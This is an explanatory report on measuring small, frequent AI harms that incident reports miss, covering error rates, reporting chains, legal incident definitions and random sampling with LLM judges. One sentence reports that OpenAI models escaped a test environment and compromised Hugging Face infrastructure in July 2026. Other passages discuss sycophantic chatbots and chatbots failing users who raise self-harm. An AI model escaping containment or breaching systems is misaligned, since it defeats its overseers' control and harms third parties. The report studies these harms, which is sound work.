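# Monitoring AI systems for small, frequent harms that incident reports miss

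## What diffuse harm is and how small errors add up

Deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for their users, mostly learn about harm by investigating reports, such as a user's complaint or a journalist's article. This works for events that people notice and think worth reporting, but it works badly for an error like a wrong date or a misheard word, which does little harm to any one person but may happen millions of times. To find these errors, a deployer has to measure how often they happen across all of a system's use, using methods that come largely from epidemiology and industrial quality control.

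Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the ordinary search results, are a typical case. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that they reach 2.5 billion people a month. When someone asked Google what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. The New York Times described the mistake in an April 2026 article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. The article included results from a test of 4,326 searches by the AI startup Oumi. About 9% of the answers were wrong in February 2026, down from 15% the previous October. Because Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, the article estimated that tens of millions of answers an hour are wrong. That estimate is too high because most searches show no overview, but a more careful one may still be in the millions. Hardly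 anyone who read "1987" had a reason to complain, and most will never find out that it was wrong.

Diffuse harm consists of many events that are each too minor to prompt a report but together do a large amount of harm. An event is too minor when the person it affects does not notice it or decides that reporting it is not worth the effort. An error is harmful only if it leaves someone worse off, for example by making them spend ten minutes checking a wrong year, and many errors have no such effect.

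### The harm sum

The size of a diffuse harm is the product of three quantities:

total harm = exposure × rate × average severity

Exposure is the number of uses, people or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the opportunity for harm to occur. The rate is the share of exposures in which the harm occurred. Average severity is the average amount of harm per harmful event, measured in money, lost minutes or some other unit.

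Suppose an assistant gives 50 million answers a month and has two faults. The numbers are invented.

| Fault | Rate | Harmful events a month | Cost of each | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and severe | 1 in 10 million | 5 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Frequent and trivial | 1 in 50 | 1 million | $0.50 | $500,000 |

The five people who lose $20,000 each will complain, probably through a lawyer, but the million affected by the trivial fault will not, although together they lose five times as much. Cutting the rate of the trivial fault from 2% to 1.5% would save $125,000 a month, more than eliminating the severe fault would.

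The sum doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An average of 50 cents could come from a million errors that cost 50 cents each, or from 990,000 harmless errors and 10,000 that cost $50 each, and a deployer should treat these cases differently. The calculation also requires a single unit of severity and rests on the assumption that tiny harms to different people add up, which some philosophers deny.

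Errors that affect different people add up, but they compound only if one error makes the next more likely or more damaging. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, argues that small nudges away from accuracy "compound across the population" once people use a system billions of times a day. That claim needs its own evidence, because the multiplication shows only that errors add up.

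### Rose's prevention paradox

Small risks add up in the same way in epidemiology. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, first published in 1985, Geoffrey Rose (2001) distinguished the question of why a particular person fell ill from the question of why a population has so much of the illness, which doctors tend to confuse. The answers can differ because a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk.

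His example was Down's syndrome, which is much more likely when the mother is older. In 100,000 births with the mix of ages in his data, mothers under 30 have 78,000 births at a risk of 0.7 per 1,000, or about 55 cases. Mothers aged 40 and over have a risk about twenty times higher, but they have only 1,000 births and about 14 cases. A programme for the high-risk mothers alone would miss most of the affected births.

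This leads to the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. In the invented example, if the error rate fell from 2% to 1.5%, someone who asks the assistant 20 questions a month would meet one fewer error every ten months. No user would notice the improvement or ask for it, but it would prevent 250,000 errors a month.

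Whether most cases come from the low-risk majority is an empirical question. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, followed a population for 29 years and found that most dementia arose among people at normal risk. But *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that focusing on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases arise there. A deployer therefore has to find out how an error is distributed before choosing whom to protect.

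Rose also observed that a cause everyone shares is the hardest to identify. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, comparing patients with healthy people would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Similarly, if an AI assistant has the same fault for all its users, comparing those users will show only who is most susceptible. Finding the fault requires a comparison with an earlier period or with people who do not use the assistant.

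### Rates, denominators, samples and intervals

A rate is a count of events divided by the number of exposures in a stated period. Without that number of exposures, the denominator, a count means little. Forty complaints in a week are a lot for a chatbot that held 1,000 conversations and almost nothing for one that held ten million. Mengesha and colleagues write that a raw count of incidents mixes how readily people report, how widely they use the system and how often its use causes harm.

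The estimate for AI Overviews uses the wrong denominator because it counts all searches, including those that don't produce an overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that only 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries run over 40 days produced an overview (64.7% for queries phrased as questions). If the 13.7% share held for all searches, the estimate would drop to around 7 million an hour.

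Even 7 million is a rough estimate, because neither study used a random sample of what people search for. In a random sample, every search has the same chance of being selected, so a few thousand answers can represent billions. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. A Google spokesperson objected that the set contains mistakes and does not resemble real searches. Oumi replied that Google's models score within about 3% of the same result on a version whose answers Google has checked. That reply addresses the mistakes but not the objection that the questions differ from what people search for.

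The choice of questions, and of what counts as a fault, can greatly change the measured error rate. Oumi used quiz questions, checked claims against the fragments of text that the overviews linked to, and judged a third of the claims unsupported. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, checked claims against the content of the cited pages, and found 11.0% unsupported. Both figures may be right for what each study measured, but neither is the rate that an ordinary user encounters.

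A true random sample will still differ from the whole by chance, and a confidence interval shows how large that difference is likely to be. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true rate 95 times in 100. Small samples give wide intervals. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited an automated content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 harmless items in one group. The observed rate is 17%, but the interval runs from 5% to 45%. A random sample of 4,326 answers with 9% wrong would give an interval of roughly 8.2% to 9.9%. The interval accounts only for chance, so a large sample drawn from the wrong questions will give a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

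### Four patterns

Small harms reach a large total in several ways, and what a deployer has to count differs between them.

Errors may spread thinly over many users. Academic references show this well because it is possible to check whether a cited work exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references had always failed to match any known work because of typing errors and gaps in the databases, so they measured the failure rate from before large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) came into use and treated any excess over it as references invented by LLMs. By August 2025 the excess was between 0.21% and 1.91% of references, depending on the collection, and they estimate 146,932 invented references for that year. In PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers,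 the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.02 points, so a few reckless authors do not explain the total. Each invented reference wastes a little of some reader's time, and of those that Zhao and colleagues traced from biology preprints to the journal version, 85.3% were still there.

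A separate study in The Lancet, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 277 by early 2026. Its overall rate is far lower than the other study's, at 4,046 fabrications in about 125.6 million references. The two studies probably count different things, but both found a steep rise.

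Harm can also build up in one person through a series of replies that may each be acceptable. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted, and gets a sympathetic, plausible answer every time. They argue that accumulation is more than a count of small failures, because an answer may gain credibility through repetition and scattered personal details may reveal more once a system combines them.

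Their scenario is an illustration, but some experimental evidence exists for this type of harm. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of four conditions for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic AI, which affirmed whatever view they held; others had a neutral AI, a challenging one or none. People felt better after the sycophantic conversations, but they rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small and rests on self-report, and the time people spent with others did not change. It is also unclear whether the harm grew with every conversation, because the shift towards the AI as a source of advice appeared early and then persisted. Still,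 a reviewer who read the replies one at a time could not have found this effect, so monitoring for it has to count people and follow them over time. A similar concern motivated a study of disempowerment in conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude.

A harm that looks rare overall may fall mostly on one group. British police run about 25,000 searches a month that compare faces from CCTV and other images with a national database. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports wrong-match rates of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of searches were of white people, 5% of Asian people and 5% of Black people. The overall rate would be about 0.5%, which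 sounds tolerable, but the rate for Black women would still be nearly 250 times the rate for white subjects. These figures come from a lower setting of the software, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms. The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

A deployer who watches only the average error rate can record an improvement even when errors rise for one group. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that was made smaller to save computing power. Its word error rate fell slightly overall, from 21.6% to 21.1%, but rose for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%.

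Some effects exist only across a population. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found the resulting stories more creative and better written than those by unaided writers, but the stories were also more alike. Each writer benefited, and the loss of variety could not be traced to any single story. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models this conflict mathematically, comparing how much each writer would choose to conform to a shared style with how much conformity would be best for everyone. This pattern does not fit easily within the definition of diffuse harm, and the harm sum does not apply to it in the usual way, because no individual output has a severity to multiply. A deployer would have to measure how similar outputs are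 to one another.

That measurement is easy to get wrong, because similarity scores can reflect the length of the texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) rescored Doshi and Hauser's stories with three different language models, and the effect held up in the standard measure of similarity. However, apparent convergence on Reddit and Stack Exchange did not hold up. On Reddit, conservative users had seemed to grow more alike after ChatGPT's release. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users remained, so the measure had mostly tracked comment length. On Stack Exchange's technical sites, length accounted for all of the apparent change.

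### Catastrophic and concealed harm

Rare catastrophic failure is the opposite of diffuse harm, with a tiny rate and enormous severity. People notice a catastrophe when it happens, so incident reports detect it well, while random sampling is close to useless. If one answer in ten million is disastrous, a sample of 10,000 has about one chance in a thousand of containing it. Li and colleagues argue that such vivid events draw attention away from harms that accumulate slowly. They say that being hard to see is a poor reason to give a harm less attention, but they do not claim that the two kinds are equally grave.

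Other harms stay hidden even though they are severe for each victim. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the Dutch government resigned. The families knew they had suffered, but the algorithm's part in it remained obscure, and it is still unclear when the discriminatory component entered the process. One well-documented family's case would have justified an investigation, whereas a single wrong museum date never would.

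### Incident reports and the deployer's view

An incident is a single event of harm or near harm that someone notices, links to an AI system and records in an incident report. The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents in 2024, drawn mainly from press coverage and other public documents. Its editors, Paeth and colleagues, acknowledge that harm spread across thousands of people, and perhaps unobservable in any one of them, is among the hardest kinds to catalogue. Triage can also give such harm a lower priority. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a classification of AI harms from 18 months of Reddit posts, has a category for low-severity annoyances and treats it as a lower priority for policymakers because many of the posts are routine usability complaints. This is sensible for each post by itself, but it ranks the posts by severity alone, which is one of the three terms in the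 harm sum.

Outsiders seldom have the other two. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either does not exist or is not public. Xu and colleagues had to build a crawler, which ran from one location in Virginia, to estimate how often AI Overviews appear. Google presumably has that number. Oumi could not tell exactly what text Google's model had received before it wrote each answer.

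A deployer can usually count how often its system is used and randomly sample outputs, including those nobody complained about. Often it can also follow one account over months, and it should know what day it changed the model. Its logs may still have gaps, as Paeth and colleagues warn, and they don't record what happens outside the product. Google can find out how many people saw 1987 as the year of the Marley museum, but it would have to ask them whether they believed it.

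## Why incident reporting misses small, frequent harms

The wrong year for the Bob Marley museum could have appeared in an incident database only if a reader had known the right year, realised that a language model had written the answer and thought the mistake worth a complaint. The complaint would then have had to meet the database's definition of an incident, and an editor would have had to enter it. Small errors drop out at each step, and the losses compound, so very few errors are recorded even if a fair share get through each step.

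### The reporting chain

Someone has to notice a harm before it can be reported, and even people whose job is to look may miss it. Most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced from biology preprints got past the journals' reviewers and editors.

A person who notices a harm then has to connect it to an AI system. A job applicant who never hears back usually can't tell whether software rejected the application, a recruiter did, or nobody read it. Sometimes even better information wouldn't show whether the harm would have happened without the system. Paeth and colleagues list this among the facts that an incident editor may never be able to establish.

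Reporting also takes effort, and most small errors aren't worth it. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4), which collects experts' views on this and other obstacles from three workshops and 87 papers. One participant expected users to answer pop-up surveys only when they were unhappy. Others pointed out that companies also have little incentive to report incidents.

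A filed report must still meet the scheme's definition and be recorded. The table below shows how many of a million small errors and a hundred severe ones pass each step. All the shares are invented, and each applies to the errors that passed the previous step. The example assumes that the scheme records every qualifying report.

| Step | Small errors: share passing | Small errors: number left | Severe errors: share passing | Severe errors: number left |
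|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | | 1,000,000 | | 100 |
| Someone notices | 30% | 300,000 | 95% | 95 |
| They attribute it to the AI | 30% | 90,000 | 80% | 76 |
| They report it | 2% | 1,800 | 70% | 53 |
| It meets the definition | 1% | 18 | 90% | 48 |

Small errors were 10,000 times as common as severe ones, but the resulting database would contain 48 severe events and 18 small ones. A reader might reasonably conclude that severe events were more common. With these shares, a severe error is about 27,000 times as likely as a small one to be recorded. The definition of an incident contributes a factor of 90, the decision to report a factor of 35, and noticing and attribution about three each.

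### How much hospital reports miss

Nobody has measured the whole chain for AI systems, but researchers have measured much of it in hospitals. A patient's chart exists whether or not anyone files an incident report, so reviewers can count the harms in the charts and check what share of them staff reported.

In a 2011 *Health Affairs* article, Classen and colleagues compared three ways of detecting harm to patients, using 795 patient records from three American hospitals. One was the Global Trigger Tool, a list of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. Reviewers search a chart for these clues and read the surrounding notes when they find one. Reviewers using the tool found 354 cases in which care had harmed a patient. An automated screen of the hospitals' administrative data found 35, and the voluntary reporting systems had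 picked up 4.

A larger study by the inspector general of the US health department, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), gives a higher figure. According to the hospitals, staff had reported about 14% of the harmful events that reviewers found in Medicare patients' records. For roughly 60% of the events, staff had not regarded the event as something to report. For about another quarter, they usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Staff judgements about what was worth reporting therefore accounted for most of the unreported events, and better detection would not have changed those judgements.

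The two results differ too much to give a standard correction factor, and neither applies directly to a chatbot. Users of a free assistant probably report a smaller share of what they notice than hospital staff do, because staff have training, a form to fill in and a professional duty to report. A wrong date is also usually less visible than a hospital patient's injury.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999, shows how everyone can notice a harm without attributing it to its cause. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks, which were already common among the older people who took it for arthritis, so a doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack had no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

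Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of a randomised trial. Among roughly 1,300 patients who took the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. At the placebo rate, more than half of the 46 would have had such an event anyway, and examining any one patient could not have shown whether Vioxx was the cause. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

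The injuries from Vioxx were grave, not small, but AI systems can also raise the rate of something that happens anyway. People misremembered dates, botched references and fell out with their friends before chatbots existed. When an assistant makes such things somewhat more frequent, each new case looks like the old ones, and the increase shows up only in a comparison of rates. Drug regulators do run statistical tests on pooled reports, but these work best when the reaction is rare without the drug.

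### Legal thresholds

Laws that require incident reports deliberately set a high threshold for what must be reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident. The table below summarizes them, and its last column gives a small harm that would normally fall outside each one.

| Scheme | What counts | Who must report | A small harm left out |
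|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk systems | An exam-marking tool that wrongly takes a mark off one script in fifty |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises such a risk | Developers of frontier models | Any number of wrong answers to everyday questions |
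| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California |
| OECD definition of an AI incident | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of human rights or of certain legal protections | Nobody; it is a reference definition | Ten minutes spent looking for a reference that does not exist |

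The European rules have the widest reach of the three laws. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or amounts to a "widespread infringement" across several member states.

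Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, but not a search engine's summaries. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report incidents to the EU's AI Office, but also only serious ones.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A guide to the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists no change to Article 73 itself, so the article may formally have kept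 its original date. But because its duty covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply.

Whether many small errors meet the threshold depends largely on interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of an incident or malfunction. A raised error rate can therefore satisfy the first half of the definition, but it is reportable only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The draft's examples of harm to health include hospitalisation and lasting or temporary impairment. Under the draft, property damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count.

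The draft can still cover harm that is large only in total. A footnote says that judging how serious a harm is should generally include its scale and scope, and breaches of fundamental rights are reportable if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. One of the draft's examples is a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from particular backgrounds, which resembles the face-matching software that British police used. But a provider can't know that its system frequently misidentifies people in one group without measuring error rates by group, as the laboratory test of the British software did.

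Under the draft, a widespread infringement falls outside Article 73 unless it also qualifies as a serious incident. This excludes much diffuse harm, even though the rule on widespread infringements concerns damage to the collective interests of people in several countries. The European Commission defends its narrow reading as a way to keep authorities from receiving reports that call for no action. That is sensible for an office that investigates individual cases, but it also means the office will receive few reports of small errors.

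The American laws cover even less. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but legislators later adopted California's definition. Under either law, a developer whose chatbot got half of all everyday questions wrong would have nothing to report unless a catastrophe followed.

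The OECD has the broadest definition in the table. It sets no minimum severity for an ordinary incident, and it allows an incident to be a "series of events", which could describe a million similar errors. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could cause harm but has not. Still, wasted time and mild misinformation don't fit well into any of its categories. Even if they did, someone would have to decide whether to count a million errors from one model as one incident or a million, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

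### What the people who keep the records report

The editors of the AI Incident Database have run into this problem with harm that is "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Paeth and colleagues give the example of a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US election. It is unclear whether one more such video harmed any single viewer, but the overall effect on the electorate may have mattered.

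The database accepts entries of this kind, but one entry then covers an effect on a whole population, while another covers a single car crash. The same editors have proposed grouping failures that a popular chatbot repeats with thousands of people as "variants" of a known incident, so that they would not have to write up each one. This would still miss the repeats that nobody reported.

Rao and colleagues list capturing large-scale impacts in incident logs as a gap in current monitoring practice, and one of their workshop participants complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. This corroboration is not fully independent, because their NIST document supports the point partly by quoting Paeth and colleagues, but it does show that people outside the database recognise the problem.

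Sidhu and colleagues start from similar premises but conclude that deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, so detection relies entirely on reports from the people affected. This is true of harm that happens outside the product, such as a decision someone makes after closing the chat window. For errors in the outputs themselves, the reverse seems true, because the people affected don't notice the errors and the deployer has the logs.

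### Why counts of reports are hard to interpret

A deployer might accept that reports miss most small harms and still hope to learn something from the trend. If complaints double, perhaps the harm has doubled too. The trouble is that the three things a raw count mixes multiply together:

reports = exposure × rate × share of harmful events that reach the record

A doubling could mean twice as much use, twice the error rate, or a newspaper article that prompted twice as many people to complain.

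For example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations with American users who sought support involved a chatbot encouraging thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. Many of these failures are far from trivial, but most happen in private and go unreported. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using figures that OpenAI had published about its users, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

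The number of entries therefore rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose 1.7-fold. Exposure, the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support, tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Someone watching only the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous, when conversations were probably becoming safer.

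These estimates are rough because they assume that users of every chatbot behave like ChatGPT's users. They also apply failure rates that OpenAI measured on deliberately challenging conversations to all conversations of this kind, which probably makes the totals too high. Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 58.6% probability that harm per conversation fell while use grew. But even if the totals were a hundred times too high, the database would have missed nearly all of these harms.

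News coverage distorts the counts further. The OECD runs an incident monitor that gathers news stories automatically, and its matching entries on self-harm rose from 8 to 77 over the same two years. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Incident databases also influence news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud a default business model. Four days later, a Guardian headline said a "study" had found such fraud on an "industrial scale".

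Self-driving cars allow a more direct test. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database between January 2019 and February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they moved together perfectly. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised it to at most 0.199.

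They also sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the state's figures. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would occur by luck, in this case 9.7%, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

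A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the database was almost no help in predicting which phase the state's figures would indicate. It contained no incidents in more than half of the months, although California received at least one collision report every month.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database does not aim to count every collision and also covers other places. With so few incidents a month, any sorting into six phases will be unstable. Still, a collision is about the easiest AI failure to report, because it is visible and the car usually belongs to a known company. A database that fails to track collisions is unlikely to capture errors such as wrong dates.

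The database doesn't record miles driven, but the state's mileage figures can be used to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed about level, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to growth in driving rather than worsening safety. Their explanation is plausible, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.274, meaning that a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate had not changed).

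### What reports do well, and whether wider definitions would help

Incident reports are good at revealing severe and unexpected events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the EU's AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

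Reports can also describe failures that no one thought to look for, whereas an audit finds the kinds of error its designers listed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Reports also contain detail that helps explain a cause. When Abraham and colleagues read the self-driving reports instead of counting them, they could pick out turning points such as the company Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They read the reports themselves after comparing the two series, so an independent panel might have done less well.

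Supporters of incident reporting could reply that the gaps come from how reporting schemes are designed. Legislators could lower the thresholds, and schemes could accept near misses, events that almost caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The AI Incident Database already includes near misses in its definition of an incident. The case for collecting them is strong for rare disasters, because near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

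Reporting near misses helps much less with diffuse harm, where the harm has already happened but nobody saw it or thought it mattered. Lowering the reporting threshold would help more, up to a point. In the worked example, abolishing the definition altogether would raise the number of recorded small errors from 18 to 1,800, but would still leave out 99.8% of them. The deployer also couldn't tell that 1,800 reports represented a million errors, because it wouldn't know what share of people notice errors or complain about them.

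Suppose instead that everyone who noticed an error and attributed it to the AI reported it, producing 90,000 reports. At five minutes each, reading them would take 7,500 hours, about a month of full-time work for 47 people. The reports would still omit the 910,000 errors that users had missed or blamed on something else. Reading a random sample of 2,000 answers would take about 167 hours, and the sample would include errors that no user had noticed.

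## Estimating an error rate from a random sample

A random sample of 2,000 answers is enough to estimate the rate of an error that affects one answer in fifty, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. If the error affects one answer in a thousand, the same sample will contain about two cases, which is too few for a useful estimate. Measuring a rare error takes more labels than most teams can produce by hand, so deployers use LLM judges, which are language models prompted to label outputs as faulty or acceptable. These judges make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the real errors.

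Social media companies met this problem first, because very little of what people see on their platforms breaks the rules. Facebook (2019) explained that it measures prevalence by views instead of posts, because content does harm when people see it and some posts reach far more people than others. Reviewers label a random sample of views. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) estimated that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views that summer included hate speech.

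An AI deployer can follow the same steps. It writes down what counts as an error, lists the uses to sample from, draws a random sample, labels each use in it, corrects for labelling mistakes and reports the error rate with its uncertainty interval.

### From a rubric to a labelled sample

A rubric is a written set of rules for deciding whether an output is faulty. "States a date, name or number that the cited page contradicts" is a better rule than "inaccurate", which is so vague that two reviewers will apply it differently. The rubric must also cover answers that nobody can check.

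A rubric with no category for a kind of fault can hide that fault even when the judge detects it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a software agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An LLM judge scored its test conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Over 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or the order confirmation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice because no other category fitted. A separate automatic check decided whether each conversation passed, and it didn't use the judge's scores. The check failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch.

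The sampling frame is the list of uses from which the sample is drawn, and the estimate describes only the uses on that list. If the logs leave out voice requests, the estimated error rate doesn't cover them. The deployer also has to choose between counting distinct answers and counting views. Counting views reflects the harm more closely, because a wrong answer that a million people see counts as a million errors instead of one. Outputs for the same user tend to be similar, so the confidence interval has to account for this if some users appear many times.

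People who label the sample shouldn't see the judge's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a test of recommendation systems, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls human labels towards it. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Meta sometimes has two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement. Reviewers' mistakes matter most when the errors being measured are rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, reviewers who wrongly fail one acceptable output in a thousand roughly double the measured rate.

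### Why complaints and flagged cases are no substitute

The complaints and filter-flagged outputs that most deployers already have are no substitute for a new sample, because complaints, like incident reports, can't be turned into a rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prevalence of such content on the image-sharing platform Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

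Reviewing flagged cases shows how often the filter is right when it flags something, but not how many errors it lets through. If the filter gets worse at catching errors, it will flag fewer outputs, and a deployer who counts flags will see an apparent improvement.

### How many outputs to label

For a simple random sample, the number of outputs needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

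where p is the true rate and h is the largest acceptable error in either direction. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a 0.1% rate to within a fifth of its value, p is 0.001 and h is 0.0002, so n is about 96,000.

| True rate | Outputs needed to estimate it within a fifth | Errors the sample will contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,700 | 94 |
| 0.5% | 19,100 | 96 |
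| 0.1% | 96,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 | 96 |

The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many errors the sample contains, and the total number of uses hardly matters. The sample needs about 96 errors to put the estimate within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, whatever that rate is. About 15 errors are enough for a deployer who only needs to be within 50%, which means sampling about 15,000 outputs if the rate is 0.1%.

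People would need 8,000 hours to label 96,000 outputs at five minutes each, which is the main reason for using LLM judges. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that LLM labelling was about 15 times faster than human review and cost less than a tenth as much. The company now measures prevalence daily, typically sampling 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy.

Some faults are so rare that a sample often contains none. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook policies with violation rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 items, and about 1,000 new labels a day for each policy. At the higher rate, a random sample of 1,000 items would contain no violations on about nine days out of ten. Reporting zero on those days would be misleading, so Facebook reported the upper end of the uncertainty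 interval instead. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n outputs contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, which is 0.3% for a sample of 1,000. Pooling several weeks of labels lowers that limit but can hide a sudden rise in the error rate.

### Stratified sampling and screening

A deployer that has some idea where the errors are can use stratified sampling to reduce the number of labels it needs. It divides the outputs into groups called strata, samples each one separately, and averages their error rates, weighting each rate by the stratum's share of all outputs.

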